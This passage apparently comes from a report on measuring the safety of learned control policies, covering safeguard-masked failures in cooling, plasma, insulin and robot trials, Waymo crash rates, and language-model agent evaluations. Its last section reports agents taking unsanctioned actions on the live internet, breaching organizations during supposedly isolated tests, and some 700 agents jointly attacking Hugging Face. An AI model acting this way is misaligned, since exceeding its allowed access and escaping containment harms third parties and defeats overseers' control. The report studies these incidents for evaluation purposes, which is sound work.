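For safety, performance during those ten minutes matters as much as the final result. A policy that temporarily gets worse may only drop a cube in a laboratory, but it could injure someone in a workplace. The learning curves show total reward, which reveals a collapse in performance but not whether the failure was dangerous. A safety dataset would need separate counts of falls, collisions and excessive force throughout training, as Safety Gym provides for its simulated robots.

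People still had to reset the robots between attempts and keep them safe. The policy also changed throughout training, so each version acted for only a short time. More than 100 training runs provide strong evidence about which training methods work, but little evidence about rare failures of any one finished policy.

### What safeguards remove from the record

The trials differ in how they protected people and equipment, and therefore in which failures they could record.

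| Trial | Length | Comparison | Main safeguards | Recorded failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooling | Three months at each of two sites | Rule-based controller on alternate days | Limits on actions, automatic fallback, operator switch | Broken limits on sensor readings, at about the same rate as the old controller |
| Plasma, TCV | About a second or less per discharge | Preset targets | Conventional start, operating limits in training | Errors in current and shape |
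| Plasma, DIII-D | Seconds per discharge | Two conventional discharges | Limits on beam power, existing control system | One instability in three learned discharges |
| Plasma, EXL-50U | Parts of more than ten discharges | Standard controller | Learned control for limited periods | None during those periods |
| Insulin | Up to five days for each of 16 patients | The same patients' first day | Doctor's approval, exclusions, standard meals | No severe lows |
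| Robots | More than 100 training runs | Other training settings | People resetting and supervising | Loss of reward |

A safeguard hides failures in the same way as a test driver who takes over from an automated vehicle. Let $T$ be a takeover and $F$ a failure that would happen if nobody intervened. The policy's own failure rate is

$$P(F)=P(T)\,P(F\mid T)+P(F\text{ and no takeover}).$$

The log provides estimates of $P(T)$ and the last term, but no information about $P(F\mid T)$. Suppose an insulin policy runs for 1,000 nights, with 20 takeovers and no severe lows. Without the safeguard, those nights could have included anywhere from zero to 20 severe lows. A longer trial would measure the takeover rate more precisely but would not remove this uncertainty.

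When a policy has the same safeguard in everyday use as in its trial, the trial measures the combination that will be used, and engineers can reasonably argue that the policy's own failure rate doesn't matter. That argument fails if a hospital later lets the policy act without a doctor's approval to save time, or if the doctors are busier than those in the trial. The DIII-D result also shows that a limit meant to protect an experiment can block the action needed to save it.

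Some of the missing information is easy to keep. A log can store the action the policy proposed, the probability it gave that action, and the state at the moment of takeover. A tester can then start simulations from that state to estimate $P(F\mid T)$. In the insulin trial, each rejected dose could be a test case for other doctors or for a patient model. Actions that the software ruled out before proposing them are harder to recover, because the log may not show that the policy favored them.

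### Driverless cars in public use

Public use produces far more experience than any of these trials. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) covers Waymo's driverless taxi service through January 2025. The study, published in the peer-reviewed journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*, compares Waymo's crash rates with human crash rates for the same types of vehicle and road in the areas where Waymo operated.

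Waymo's overall crash rate was lower than the benchmark, by a statistically significant margin, in all three categories studied: crashes with any reported injury, crashes with an airbag deployment, and crashes with a suspected serious injury or worse. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections. The rate of these collisions was 96% below the benchmark for those with a reported injury (95% interval 87% to 99%) and 91% below it for those with an airbag deployment (76% to 98%).

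Even the lower ends of those intervals are large improvements, so chance alone can't account for them. Errors in the human benchmark are a more serious concern, because police records miss some crashes and human drivers don't use the same streets at the same times as taxis. These errors would have to be very large to reverse the result for intersections, but they could matter more for crash types with smaller reductions.

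The researchers worked for Waymo, which supplied the mileage. The crash reports came from the federal reporting system, so outsiders can recount the crashes and challenge how the study classified them, but they can't check the mileage in the same way. Peer review makes the analysis more likely to be sound, though reviewers don't normally audit a company's vehicle logs.

Deaths remain too rare for a useful comparison, since human drivers at the national rate would average only about 0.6 deaths over 56.7 million miles. Unusual disasters, such as a single software fault that affects many cars at once, are also too rare to compare.

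The study also combines miles from different versions of the software, so its results don't describe any single version. These figures don't measure reinforcement learning either, because a driverless taxi service depends on sensors, maps, several learned models, hand-written rules, remote staff and decisions about where and when to operate. A better sensor or a smaller service area could lower the crash rate without any change to the driving policy. To isolate a learned policy's contribution, the company would have to compare that policy with another in otherwise identical vehicles, preferably by assigning trips to the two at random. The cooling trials made this kind of comparison on a small scale by using alternating days.

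### Language-model agents

Developers use reinforcement learning as part of training language-model agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with software tools. Tests of these agents have recently produced real failures of a kind that the physical trials were designed to avoid. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, reported that agents took unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 test runs (8.2%). The 95% interval is about 4% to 15% if the runs were independent, but repeated runs of the same model on similar tasks tend to fail in similar ways, so the true uncertainty is probably greater.

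Evaluators choose the model, tasks, tools and instructions, and often pick situations likely to reveal a problem, so the 8.2% doesn't estimate how often agents do this in ordinary use. Estimating that rate would require a representative sample of what customers ask agents to do, under the permissions and monitoring that apply to those customers. The rate could be much lower than in a test, or higher for some kinds of work.

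In several other evaluations in 2026, models reached real systems even though the evaluators believed the tests were isolated. Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had breached three organizations during misconfigured tests. In August, OpenAI and two outside research groups, METR and Redwood, published reports on an incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack, and that the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

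These reports give outsiders unusually detailed evidence about how a failure developed. But the 700 agents shared an environment and communicated with each other, so they are closer to one failure than to 700 for estimating a failure rate. A researcher would also need to know how many comparable evaluations stayed contained, including those nobody had reason to investigate.
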